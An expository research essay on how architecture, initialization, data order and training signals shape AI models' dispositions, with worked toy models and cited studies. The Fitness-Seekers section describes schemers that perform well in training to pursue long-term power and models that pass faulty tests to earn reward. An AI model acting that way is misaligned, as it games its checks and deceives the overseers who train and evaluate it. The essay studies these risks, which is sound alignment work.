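# Architecture, Initialization and Data Order versus Training Signals in Shaping What AI Models Are Disposed to Do

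## What a training signal fixes and what it leaves open

The dispositions of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are its stable tendencies to act in certain ways across situations, including situations absent from its training. A chatbot may tend to flatter its users or to admit when it does not know an answer. Developers shape such tendencies mostly through a training signal. They supply example answers or score the model's own answers, and a procedure adjusts the model until its outputs do well. The signal covers only the sampled cases, and many different internal arrangements can do equally well on them. The resulting arrangement also depends on the architecture (the fixed plan of the model's computations), the initialization (the values of its adjustable numbers when a stage of training begins), the order of the data, and regularization (any added pressure beyond fitting the data).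 Researchers disagree about how much each of these factors matters. The disagreement is most important to developers who want a model to be indifferent to something, such as whether a false answer would please the person asking.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a disposition as having a characteristic manifestation under some stimulus condition. Solubility, the standard example, manifests as dissolving in water. Sugar in a dry jar is still soluble, though nobody can see that by looking at it. A model's dispositions can't be observed directly either. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) treats them as hidden quantities that a tester infers from behaviour across many prompts and contexts. Its examples include suggestibility, readiness to decline a question, and sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Having such dispositions doesn't imply inner experience.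 Dispositions also differ from capabilities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) points out that a system with strong communication skills but little tendency to manipulate is less likely to succeed at persuasion.

There is some evidence that language models have tendencies of this kind that survive a change of instructions. *EigenBench* (2025) tested five models under instructions to adopt each of five personas, including a utilitarian, a Taoist and a corporate one, and computed a trust score for each of the 25 pairings. The persona accounted for 79% of the variance in the scores and the underlying model for the other 21%.

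### How training changes a model

A neural network is a long calculation that turns an input into numbers, combines them layer by layer, and produces an output. The multipliers in the calculation are called weights, and a large language model has billions of them. The architecture determines which numbers are combined, and training sets the weights. The intermediate results are called activations, and a pattern of activations that encodes something is called a representation.

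Nearly all training uses some version of gradient descent. A loss function turns the gap between the output and the target into a single number. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss would change if each weight increased slightly, and the procedure moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The update is w ← w − η∇L(w), where ∇L(w) is the gradient and η is the step size. Each step starts from the current weights. Once the loss reaches its minimum, the gradient is zero and the weights stop changing, whatever route they took to get there.

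Pretraining begins from random weights. The network processes an enormous and varied body of text, assigning probabilities at each point to the possible next words or word fragments. The loss is high when the network gave the actual continuation a low probability. Over many steps, the network learns to continue almost any kind of text in almost any voice, because doing so lowers the loss on such varied text. This loss includes no standard for how an assistant should behave.

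Fine-tuning continues gradient descent on a smaller, targeted dataset, such as questions paired with good answers, with the pretrained weights as the initialization. A short run of small steps leaves the weights close to where they started, so a fine-tuned model keeps much of what pretraining produced, including features that the new examples don't involve.

Reinforcement learning replaces example answers with scores. The model generates several answers, a reward function scores them, and the update makes the high-scoring answers more probable. *RL's Razor* (2025) describes the common policy-gradient methods as reweighting, in which the model samples outputs that are already likely and the reward shifts probability among them. For language models, the reward often comes from a second network trained on human comparisons of answers. A large model can quickly find shortcuts in such a reward,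 as *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) explains, so developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. This penalty is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the exact effect of that penalty. If π₀(y) is the probability of answer y before training, R(y) its reward and β the strength of the penalty, then the best policy gives y a probability proportional to π₀(y)·exp(R(y)/β). Suppose two answers to the same question earn the same reward, but had probabilities of 40% and 10% before training. Their exponential factors are equal, so the first is still four times as likely as the second under the best policy. Training therefore raises the probability of higher-reward answers relative to lower-reward ones, but keeps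 the starting model's ratio between answers with equal rewards. Dropping the penalty does not remove this dependence on the starting model. *RL's Razor* shows that, under suitable conditions, policy gradient converges to the optimal policy closest to the starting one in KL divergence.

Each of these methods is behavioural training, in which the loss or reward depends only on the model's outputs.

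### Why finite data never single out one function

Suppose an object has three yes-or-no features and a learner must sort objects into two classes. There are eight possible objects and therefore 2⁸, or 256, possible rules for sorting them. If the learner sees the correct classes of seven objects, two rules remain, and they differ only on the eighth object. If it sees five, eight rules remain, and for each unseen object, half of them give one answer and half the other. A learner that treated all consistent rules alike would therefore have no basis for predicting the class of any unseen object, however much data it had.

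The computer scientist Tom Mitchell made this argument in 1980 and concluded that a learner needs bias in order to generalize. Gordon and desJardins, in a survey, quote his definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from consistency with the examples. Researchers now usually call this inductive bias, and the term is not pejorative. Gordon and desJardins divide it into representational bias, which limits the rules a learner can express, and procedural bias, which governs how the learner searches among them. In a neural network, the architecture supplies much of the representational bias, while initialization, step size and data order are part of the procedural bias.

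Different architectures have different biases. Wilson and Frank (2023), in *Inductive Bias Is in the Eye of the Beholder*, gave networks with different architectures the same training signal, just four nine-letter strings, each mapped to a letter. For example, aaaabaaaa maps to b. At least three rules fit all four strings: output the middle letter, output the fifth letter, or output the rarest letter present. Test strings such as baaaa distinguish the rarest-letter rule, which gives b, from the other two, which give a. Of 100 convolutional networks (an architecture that slides small filters along its input), 84 followed the fifth-letter rule on every test string. Of 100 transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, 79 followed the rarest-letter rule on every test string.

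Wilson and Frank then varied the lengths of the strings and made short ones more common than long ones, as a recursive grammar would. With this richer data, the convolutional networks leaned towards the middle-letter rule, but the transformers still favoured counting. Richer data can therefore shift a bias in one architecture and not in another, and an experimenter could not have predicted from the four original strings which architecture would change.

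### A model with two weights

A simple example that can be solved by hand shows each of these influences separately. Suppose a model computes f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is 1 when an answer is true, x₂ is 1 when it pleases the user, and f is how strongly the model endorses it. A developer trains the model only on answers that are both true and pleasing (x₁ = x₂ = 1), with a target of 1. The loss is ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)², which is zero anywhere on the line w₁ + w₂ = 1. Testing the model on a pleasing falsehood (x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1) shows which of these solutions it learned.

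If both weights start at zero, they rise together, because the two features are identical in training and so both weights have the same gradient. With a step size of 0.1, they reach (0.1, 0.1) and then (0.18, 0.18). The remaining error shrinks by a fifth at every step until the weights settle at (0.5, 0.5), which gives the pleasing falsehood an endorsement score of 0.5.

If the architecture instead multiplies x₂ by 3 before applying the weight, the gradient on w₂ is three times that on w₁, and the weights settle at (0.1, 0.3). The model still outputs exactly 1 in training, but feature 2 contributes 0.9 of it, and the pleasing falsehood scores 0.9.

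If the architecture stays the same but the weights start at (1, 0), the model already fits, so the gradient is zero and the weights never move. The pleasing falsehood scores 0. Weight decay, a regularizer that steadily shrinks all weights, changes this outcome. It pulls w₁ down, which lowers the output below 1, and the gradient then raises both weights equally. The difference between them shrinks, and the model drifts along the line towards (0.5, 0.5), the smallest weights that fit. With a step size of 0.1 and a decay strength of 0.01, the difference takes about 700 steps to halve, whereas a model starting from zero closes 95% of its error in 14 steps. Large networks can show a similar delay.

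Data order can have the same effect as a starting point. If a model with zero weights trains first on answers that are true but not pleasing (x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, target 1), its weights move to (1, 0). Later training on the joint case changes nothing, because the model already fits it. This result is partly due to the data, since (1, 0) is the only solution that fits both cases. Reversing the stages isolates the effect of order. The joint case first moves the weights to (0.5, 0.5), and the second stage then raises only w₁, ending at (1, 0.5). This model has trained on the same two cases but gives the pleasing falsehood a score of 0.5.

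| Training | Final weights | True and pleasing | False and pleasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| From (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| From (0, 0), with x₂ tripled | (0.1, 0.3) | 1 | 0.9 |
| From (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| From (1, 0), with slight weight decay | about (0.5, 0.5) | about 1 | about 0.5 |
| From (0, 0), x₁ alone and then both | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| From (0, 0), both and then x₁ alone | (1, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
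| From anywhere, with the pleasing falsehood added to training | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |

The last row is the strongest point in favour of training signals. It adds the case x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 with a target of 0, and training uses both cases together. The new case requires w₂ = 0, and the original case then requires w₁ = 1. The starting weights and the tripling of x₂ no longer matter, though they still would if the original case were only repeated, however many times. The slight weight decay moves the answer only to about (0.98, 0.01).

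The first rows follow a well-known rule for linear models with fewer data points than weights. If gradient descent with very small steps converges to a perfect fit, it reaches the one nearest to its starting point. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models* (2022) derives this rule from a broader theory. How a programmer writes the weights can also matter. In *High-Dimensional Linear Regression via Implicit Regularization* (2019), each weight is the product of two factors that start close to zero. Under suitable conditions, descent then favours solutions that rely on few features. If the model with x₂ tripled were written this way, with all the factors starting at the same small value, feature 2's share of the output would rise from 0.9 towards 1.

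The added case determined the weights only because the model had just two of them. With a third weight, w₃, on the product x₁x₂, the same two training cases no longer determine the score of a truth that does not please. Descent from zero now reaches w₁ = 0.5, w₂ = 0, w₃ = 0.5. The pleasing falsehood still scores 0, as it must to fit the data, but a truth that does not please scores only 0.5.

### The same gap in real networks

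D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They compare it to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations. They test for underspecification by retraining with a different random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, and checking whether behaviour changes on unusual inputs. If the training data simply rewarded the wrong thing, every run should show the same fault, so divergence between runs means that the data did not determine the behaviour. They found such divergence in every application they studied, from medical imaging to language.

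The clearest case is *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, in which McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies had the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small final layer and the order of the training examples. On new sentences from the same source as the training data, their accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. The researchers also tested the copies on examples unlike the training data. In one category, which covered questions such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies that the lawyer visited the doctor, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

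The average in that category was 19%, where guessing would give 50%. So most copies had adopted some version of the same shortcut, treating sentences made of the same words as implying each other, but how strongly they relied on it varied by chance. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work found that the copies relying on syntax and those relying on the shortcut sit in separate basins of the loss, which are low-loss regions with higher loss between them.

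Training runs do not always diverge widely. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with realistic shifts between training and use, provides several training domains per dataset and an out-of-distribution set for choosing among models. Across its datasets, excluding two that test on small subgroups, the standard deviation in performance between runs averaged 2.6 percentage points out of distribution and 2.0 in distribution. The varied domains may play the same role as the added case in the two-weight model, though *WILDS* offers them only as a possible explanation. Runs that agree can still be wrong, since a shared bias can lead them all to the same mistake.

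### Three meanings of invariance

A model is invariant to an irrelevant feature of its input when changing that feature makes no difference. This can mean no difference to its outputs on the training cases, to its outputs on every possible input, or to its internal state. People often switch from one of these meanings to another when they argue about training.

The absolute value function, y = |x|, which gives the same output for x and −x, shows how the first two differ. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, note that a network trained on samples from an interval around zero can match the function there but fail to extend it systematically outside. A repeating triangle wave would fit the interval from −1 to 1 just as well. Test data from the same interval would not show how the network behaves outside it.

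A network with two internal units, h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₂, and output h₁ − h₂ shows how the second meaning differs from the third. The output equals x₁ for every input, so it is invariant to x₂, but both internal units depend on x₂. A simpler network that only passes x₁ to the output behaves identically, so any loss computed from outputs alone is the same for both networks on any data. Weight decay does distinguish them, because the squared weights sum to 5 in the first network and 2 in the second. The internal difference can also affect behavior later. If further training weakens the output weight on h₂ from −1 to −0.8, the first network's output becomes x₁ + 0.2x₂, which now depends on x₂.

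Real networks can also produce the same outputs with different internals. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a nearly symmetric skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. One came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing the ones they liked, and the other was trained by gradient descent to copy the first. The pictures are effectively identical, and each shows its network's output for every input in the grid. In the bred network, the symmetry appears in early layers and persists, while in the trained network the two halves do not match until the final layer, and changing a single weight usually breaks the symmetry. The two architectures were the same except for some additional connections available to the trained network.

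*On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* (Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues, 2023) compared built-in and learned rotation invariance on handwritten digits in four rotations. A network with invariance built into its first layer classified 94.6% of digits correctly, and an ordinary network trained on rotated copies classified 94.0% correctly. The researchers then mapped which pixels mattered most to each decision, turned the maps to a common orientation and compared them. Similarity across rotations was 1.00 for the built-in invariance and 0.17 for the learned one. Such maps are only a proxy for internal state, but the activations also differed across rotations when invariance was learned. In the last layer before the output, different rotations of one digit could be far apart while staying within the region for the right class.

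Such internal differences matter when training resumes. Lehman and Stanley built by hand a network that computes |x| as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), so that x and −x produce the same activations from the second layer onwards. They compared it with trained networks of the same size that matched the function on the training range. They then fine-tuned both kinds of network on positive x only, moving the slope from 1 to 0.25 and back in small increments, twenty times. On negative x, which the fine-tuning never included, the hand-built network lost little accuracy, while the trained networks deteriorated much faster. The small increments were necessary, because a single large jump in slope also damaged the hand-built network. The hand-built network's advantage disappeared when the new target was a saw-tooth wave, which does not share the symmetry.

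## The case that broad behavioural training is enough

Lehman and Stanley's trained networks lost accuracy on negative x because fine-tuning covered only positive x. A defender of behavioural training would attribute such failures to gaps in particular training sets, which developers can fill. An invariance is a long list of constraints on behaviour. For example, a model that is indifferent to pleasing the user must judge each claim the same way whether or not the user would like the answer, and a developer can train and score the model on many such pairs of cases. Consistency training does this directly by teaching a model to respond to an altered prompt as it does to the original. A model that passed on thousands of varied pairs could still favour flattery elsewhere, but only by treating the untested cases as exceptions.

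*Broadening the training set for alignment* gives the practical version of this argument, which is that a wider training set leaves fewer cases in deployment that are far from anything the model has seen. Some evidence from Anthropic supports this. When the company trained Claude 4, nearly all of its harmlessness training environments were chats in which the model had no tools. It then added tool definitions that were useless for the user's request and made the system prompts more varied, but kept the requests themselves the same. These changes substantially reduced agentic misalignment, meaning harmful actions by a model working as an agent.

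OpenAI mixed a small amount of reinforcement learning data that rewarded beneficial traits into a broader training run. The model became more truthful and more open to correction, and it improved on dozens of evaluations of behaviours such as deception and harmful advice. The improvement extended to domains, tasks and graders absent from training, even when the trait data came from a single domain. The single-domain result supports behavioural training but counts against the argument that it works by covering many domains, because something other than coverage must explain the improvement in the domains left out.

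### Averaging over irrelevant changes

A short derivation supports the argument in a simple setting. Take a group of n transformations that never change the correct label, such as the four quarter-turns of a photograph of a shoe. (In a group, any two transformations in succession amount to another one in the set, and each can be undone.) Data augmentation adds every transformed copy of each example to the training data, with the label unchanged. For any predictor f, define an averaged predictor

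f°(x) = (1/n) Σ f(gx),

where the sum runs over all the transformations g. This predictor is exactly invariant, because turning the photograph first only reorders the terms of the sum.

Now suppose the loss ℓ is a convex function of the prediction, as squared error is. Jensen's inequality states that the loss of an average prediction is at most the average of the separate losses:

ℓ(f°(x), y) ≤ (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(gx), y).

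The right-hand side is the mean loss of f over the transformed copies of x. The left-hand side is the mean loss of f° over the same copies, since f° gives the same answer on all of them. Averaging therefore never raises the loss on transformed data, as Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020) prove in *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks*. If a model outputs 0.9 and 0.5 on two versions of an input whose target is 1, its squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. The averaged output of 0.7 has a squared error of 0.09.

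Suppose also that the model class is closed under averaging, so that it contains f° whenever it contains f. If any model achieves the lowest possible loss, then an invariant one does too. With squared error, every model with the lowest loss must give the same output for all copies of a training example, because any variation among those outputs adds to the loss.

The inequality applies only to transformed copies of the training examples. For linear models, Lyle and colleagues show that the best weights are invariant, so the invariance holds for every input. They find no such guarantee for deep networks. As their networks trained on rotated digits became less sensitive to the rotation of digits, they became more sensitive to the rotation of clothing pictures. A network of fixed size may also be too small to represent f°, and gradient descent may not find the best-scoring model.

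The derivation doesn't constrain a model's internals either. Suppose the group contains only a mirror reflection and the identity, which leaves the image unchanged. We can build f° by running one copy of f on the image and another on its reflection, then averaging their outputs. Reflecting the image swaps the two copies' activations, which changes the internal state without changing the output.

One extension does cover unfamiliar inputs. In *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, Gerken and Kessel (2024) prove that, with full augmentation, the average output of very wide networks trained from different random initial weights is equivariant. This means that transforming the input transforms the output in a matching way, with invariance as a special case. The result holds for every input, throughout training and even before it starts, but the individual networks aren't equivariant. *Ensembles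 provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) extends the proof to networks of finite width, assuming that the distribution of initial weights already has the symmetry and that the architecture meets a related condition. The guarantee therefore depends on initialization as well as data, and a developer who deploys a single network doesn't get it.

### What competence at many goals implies

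Some theorems use an agent's behaviour alone to draw conclusions about what it has learned. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent whose chance of success on each goal of up to n successive steps is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They prove that the agent's choices determine an estimate of every transition probability P in its environment, with an error of at most √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))). For P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075. Their method gives the agent either-or goals and infers from its choices which outcome is more likely.

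The proof assumes a finite, fully observed environment but nothing about the agent's architecture or training. The agent must have foresight, since one that is competent only at immediate outcomes need not reveal anything about these probabilities. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) had already shown that an agent that performs well under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. Broad competence can therefore require a model to acquire certain knowledge, whatever its inductive bias. But these theorems take the goals as given, so they can't show which goals a model would adopt.

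### Why varied training favours general patterns

A general habit gets practice in every context where it helps, while a narrow trick gets practice only in its own. *Physics of RL*, a post that presents a toy model of reinforcement learning, works out when this advantage is decisive. The general habit in the model is reward-seeking, which means reasoning about how to obtain reward and then acting on the conclusion. It competes with local heuristics that each work in one environment. Expected reward in an environment is

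R = p·s + (1 − p)·h,

where p is the probability that the model engages in reward-seeking, s is its expected reward when it does, and h is its expected reward when it doesn't. Each of the three is a sigmoid (an S-shaped function between 0 and 1) of a hidden number that training adjusts.

Differentiating R shows that the pressure on the hidden number behind p is p(1 − p)(s − h). If p starts at 0.001 and reward-seeking's advantage, s − h, is 0.4, the pressure is only about 0.0004. Meanwhile, the local heuristic gets 99.9% of the practice, so it can improve enough to match reward-seeking's score before reward-seeking becomes common. The pressure disappears once the scores are equal.

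More environments can reverse this outcome. Suppose there are 100 similar environments, and half of each one's update to p carries over to every other. The habit then grows about 50 times as fast, while heuristics that don't transfer improve no faster than before. In the post's simulations, reward-seeking needs more environments to dominate when its initial probability is lower, and the relationship is nearly a straight line on logarithmic axes.

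The model assumes that every attempt either is or isn't reward-seeking, that both approaches can eventually earn full reward, and that skill at one doesn't help the other. It also assumes that training covers all environments in parallel and that transfers between them add up. Diversity favours reward-seeking only if the habit also earns more on average and transfers at least as well as the heuristics. The post calls several of these assumptions unrealistic and proposes experiments on language models to test them.

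The equations are not specific to reward-seeking, so a habit of checking whether a claim is true would gain from diversity in the same way if it earned more reward across many tasks. Supporters of broad training want that result, but the post's own example is less welcome to them. A model that reasons about its grader could behave well wherever it predicts it will be graded and badly elsewhere. It could also behave well everywhere, if it reasons about what a good grader would reward. Because honesty and reward-seeking are both general, diversity alone does not determine which one a model learns.

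### Choosing cases that separate two goals

Developers can do better than random variety if they find cases where the intended goal and an unwanted substitute require different actions. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study this approach in small grid-worlds in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. In one, a mouse earns reward for reaching cheese that is usually in the top-left corner of a maze. Going to the corner is a proxy goal that works in most training levels but fails when the cheese is elsewhere.

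Ordinary training maximizes average reward over a fixed mix of levels. If returns run from 0 to 1 and the two goals require different behaviour in only 1% of levels, an agent that ignores the cheese loses at most 0.01 on average. The paper's first theorem generalizes this. When such levels are rarer than the training error a developer tolerates, some agent that pursues the proxy counts as a success. The theorem doesn't model inductive bias, so it shows only that training could produce such an agent.

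The second theorem replaces the fixed mix with an adversary that chooses levels to maximize regret, the gap between the agent's expected return and the best achievable. An agent that observes the whole level could in principle play every level optimally, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. An agent within ε of that minimum therefore has regret of at most ε on any mix of levels, including the mix it meets in deployment. An agent that always went to the corner would fail this test because the adversary would choose levels with the cheese elsewhere.

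Designers need levels where the proxy goal and the intended goal lead to different behaviour, and a reward that is correct on those levels, but they don't need to know the proxy goal in advance. For a chatbot, they need a grader that correctly judges pleasing falsehoods, which are the answers most likely to fool a human judge.

Agents trained on randomly sampled levels pursued the proxy until separating levels made up about 10% of training in two of the grid-worlds and about 1% in the third. The most advanced regret-based method, which edited promising levels and calculated the best possible return exactly, remained robust in all three grid-worlds at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000. That exact calculation is rarely available outside such simple worlds. When the same method had to estimate the best return from the agent's own play, it did worse than random sampling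 in the most complex grid-world, where the agent seldom achieved a high return by chance. When the initial mix contained no separating levels, the method could succeed only if its edits could create them.

### Values as ordinary supervised learning

The researcher Beren Millidge argues that learned values should generalize like anything else networks learn from examples. A reward model is trained by ordinary supervised learning on situations paired with scores, so it should handle new situations about as well as other networks trained this way. A capable agent trained against it will then work towards the outcomes it scores highly. In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), Millidge adds that judging outcomes is easier than achieving them. Reward models are often just a small network, or even a single layer, on top of a much larger model.

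Millidge answers the common objection that countless reward functions fit any set of examples, almost all of them bad, by arguing that the same reasoning would rule out all learning. Learners succeed because they have the sort of bias that Mitchell described, in this case a penalty on complexity, which eliminates most of the absurd reward functions. Millidge expects the remaining ones to be fairly close to human values, partly because people write so much about right and wrong, but considers this an empirical question.

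*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* disputes the analogy, arguing that a bias towards simplicity helps competence generalize much more than it helps good values, and that models' confusion about what their supervisors want is not the main obstacle. Also, a chatbot usually answers its users without consulting the reward model used to train it, so even an excellent reward model doesn't determine what the chatbot does in cases that training never sampled. Millidge's reply to the objection also relies on inductive bias, since he predicts that the learner's bias towards simplicity will select a good set of values.

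### Internal invariances from reward

Behavioural training can also produce invariance inside a network. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, trained two networks to find a goal in a maze with six successive two-way choices. The networks had the same architecture up to their output layers and received the same images and rewards, and both learned to solve the maze. One used DQN, which estimates how much future reward each action will bring. The other used PPO, which adjusts action probabilities directly and is also common in training language models.

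The researchers then compared the networks' activations at different positions. Two positions are structurally equivalent if relabelling the directions turns one into the other without changing the rewards or the effects of actions. Positions can also share a best action without being structurally equivalent. DQN produced similar activations for structurally equivalent positions, while PPO did so for positions with the same best action. Overlap between the two kinds of pair doesn't explain PPO's pattern, since only 5% of the pairs that shared a best action were also structurally equivalent.

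DQN and PPO also collect their data differently, so the researchers ran a third algorithm, a version of SARSA, in a smaller maze. It estimates future reward as DQN does but learns from its current behaviour as PPO does. Its activations followed DQN's pattern, which suggests that the learning objective is the main cause of the difference. The researchers found weaker versions of the same contrast in a pole-balancing task and in the video game Pong.

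These differences may matter when an agent moves to a new task. Training first on Space Invaders raised DQN's average score on Breakout from 4.15 to 5.45, but left PPO's almost unchanged, at 5.06 compared with 5.13. The same training halved DQN's score on Pong, where the symmetry runs in a different direction. Each average comes from only three runs, and the link between internal symmetry and transfer is a correlation.

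For supporters of behavioural training, the maze result shows that internal invariance can arise without anyone building it in or scoring the activations. But it also helps their opponents, because success at the task did not determine which invariance formed. The two networks had the same architecture and rewards and both solved the maze, yet they became insensitive to different things.

A supporter could answer that the algorithms require different outputs. DQN has to estimate values accurately, so it must distinguish positions that share a best action but differ in future reward. Richer outputs might then constrain the internals more tightly. However, the PPO network's shared layers also fed an output that estimated future reward, and its activations still grouped positions by action. Halvagal and colleagues have no theory of which symmetries an algorithm will produce, so a developer can't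 yet infer the resulting invariance from the reward.

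## The case that the learner's biases choose among equally rewarded motivations

If two networks can solve the same maze for the same rewards and still become insensitive to different things, two models might also earn the same rewards with different motivations. A chatbot that aims at the truth and one that aims at its grader's approval give the same answers wherever the grader is right, so reward can't separate them on those cases. On this second position, the learner's inductive biases, including whatever pretraining has already built into the model, determine which motivation develops.

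The behavioural selection model is a detailed version of this view. It explains an AI's behaviour in terms of many cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the model that affect its actions. A pattern has influence to the extent that removing it would change what the model does. Reinforcement learning gives more influence to patterns that cause rewarded actions. When several patterns are equally good at earning reward, or equally "fit", implicit priors determine which of them gain influence. These priors cover everything other than reward that makes a pattern more likely to form and last.

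In this model, a motivation is a pattern that favours actions it predicts will lead to a particular outcome. The word summarises how the system behaves and doesn't imply feelings or a separate "goal" component.

### Three ways to earn full reward

*Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sorts the fittest motivations into three families. Fitness-seekers aim at reward itself or at something closely tied to it, such as staying in use. Schemers perform well in training because they want a later consequence of doing so, such as long-term power. Kludges are bundles of narrower motivations, such as making tests pass in coding tasks and flattering users in conversation, that together earn full reward.

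Suppose a coding assistant earns reward for passing tests, and some of the tests are faulty. A fitness-seeker satisfies the faulty tests because that brings reward. A schemer satisfies them because developers might retrain or withdraw a model that scored badly. A kludge satisfies them out of a habit of making tests pass. All three write the same code, but they could act very differently later. If developers honestly offered the model control of its own reward inside a sealed test environment, a reward-seeker would in theory accept, while a schemer might refuse in order to preserve its chance of being deployed. A kludge's response would depend on which of its habits the offer triggered.

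This list omits the motivation the developers wanted. A model that simply tried to write working code would leave a faulty test failing and lose reward, so it would be less fit than all three. Developers can repair the tests or use inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that exploiting a flaw is acceptable, so that exploiting it no longer conflicts with following instructions. Redwood Research expects this to bring well-intentioned motivations close to maximum fitness. Even then, these motivations would only tie with the others, and the priors would determine which one the model learned.

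Those priors point in different directions. A preference for simplicity favours one goal that applies everywhere, while a preference for speed favours a kludge of rules of thumb, which need less calculation. Schemers also have to stop pursuing reward once it no longer helps with their long-term goal. Training never exercises that condition, so the machinery for it might degrade and leave a fitness-seeker. Pretraining may favour the intended motivation if the text describes it often and clearly. The behavioural selection model has no common scale for weighing these considerations.

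### Selection in a mixture of policies

One special case is simple enough to solve. A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible answers to each prompt. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, treat a model as a mixture of N fixed policies:

π(y|x) = Σ wᵢπᵢ(y|x), with wᵢ = exp(ηᵢ)/Σ exp(ηⱼ).

Training can adjust only the numbers ηᵢ, which set the weights. If policy i earns an average reward of rᵢ on the training prompts, the mixture earns R = Σ wᵢrᵢ. Raising ηᵢ increases wᵢ at the rate wᵢ(1 − wᵢ) and reduces every other weight wⱼ at the rate wᵢwⱼ. Adding up the effects on R gives the gradient, so under gradient ascent with very small steps

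dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ(rᵢ − R).

A policy gains weight when it does better than the current average and loses weight when it does worse. Because of the factor wᵢ, a policy's weight changes slowly when it is small, however good the policy is.

Both of the paper's results follow from a change of variable. Let vᵢ = exp(−ηᵢ) and Z = Σ exp(ηⱼ), so that wᵢ = 1/(vᵢZ). A heavy policy has a small v. Then

dvᵢ/dt = −vᵢwᵢ(rᵢ − R) = −(rᵢ − R)/Z,

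which no longer depends on the policy's own weight.

If policy i has the highest reward, r*, and policy k has a lower reward, rₖ, then the gap vₖ − vᵢ grows at the rate (r* − rₖ)/Z. The proof shows that this growth never levels off. Policy i's reward is always at least average, so vᵢ cannot rise, and vₖ must therefore grow without limit. The ratio wₖ/wᵢ equals vᵢ/vₖ, so it falls to zero and policy k vanishes.

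Now take two policies, i and j, that both earn r*. Their v's change at the same rate, so the gap c = vⱼ − vᵢ stays constant. The ratio of their weights is

wᵢ/wⱼ = vⱼ/vᵢ = 1 + c/vᵢ.

If policy i starts with more weight, c is positive. As long as some worse policy keeps R below r*, vᵢ keeps falling and the ratio keeps rising. Training therefore amplifies one optimal policy's initial advantage over another, even though both earn the same reward.

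For example, suppose three policies have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.8, so the gradients are 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 and 0.2 × (−0.8) = −0.16. A single step of size 1 adds these gradients to the η's, which multiplies the weights by e^0.10, e^0.06 and e^−0.16 before they are rescaled to sum to 1. The last row of the table comes from following the small-step equations until the unrewarded policy's weight has fallen to 1%.

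| | Policy 1 (reward 1) | Policy 2 (reward 1) | Policy 3 (reward 0) | Ratio of policy 1 to policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.67 |
| After one step | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 1.73 |
| When policy 3 reaches 1% | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 3.75 |

Barzdukas and colleagues leave open whether the lighter of two optimal policies eventually disappears, but in this example it must. The three gradients always sum to zero, so the product v₁v₂v₃ never changes. As v₃ grows without limit, v₁v₂ has to shrink to zero. Because v₂ stays a fixed distance above v₁, only v₁ shrinks to zero, which gives policy 1 all the weight.

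The amplification depends on the update rule. The paper also considers natural gradient ascent, which rescales each step according to how strongly the η's affect the probabilities. Under this rule, the suboptimal policy still vanishes, but the ratio between the two optimal policies stays at 1.67, so the original preference persists without growing. A KL penalty similarly preserves the starting model's ratio between equally rewarded answers.

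### Alice and Bob

The researchers then built language models that behave approximately like such mixtures. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, on 1,500 example answers to multiple-choice science questions. Each question was labeled "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" and was otherwise the same under either label. The answers came from two invented characters, who each give their name before answering. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while Bob does the reverse. After fine-tuning, the model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half.

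The model then underwent reinforcement learning on label A only, which rewarded correct answers but not the choice of name. Across five random seeds, it came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 under label A and fell from 0.40 to 0 under label B. Training on label B instead produced the opposite pattern. Because the questions were the same under both labels, the model still had the knowledge it needed but had stopped using the character that would have answered.

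Bob loses here because he earns less reward under label A. A character who answers correctly under both labels would have earned exactly as much as Alice, but no such character appeared. The original Gemma model, which answered about 65% of the questions correctly, presumably behaved much like this character, since the labels had no meaning before fine-tuning. But fine-tuning left this general policy with almost no weight, so reinforcement learning had very little of it to amplify.

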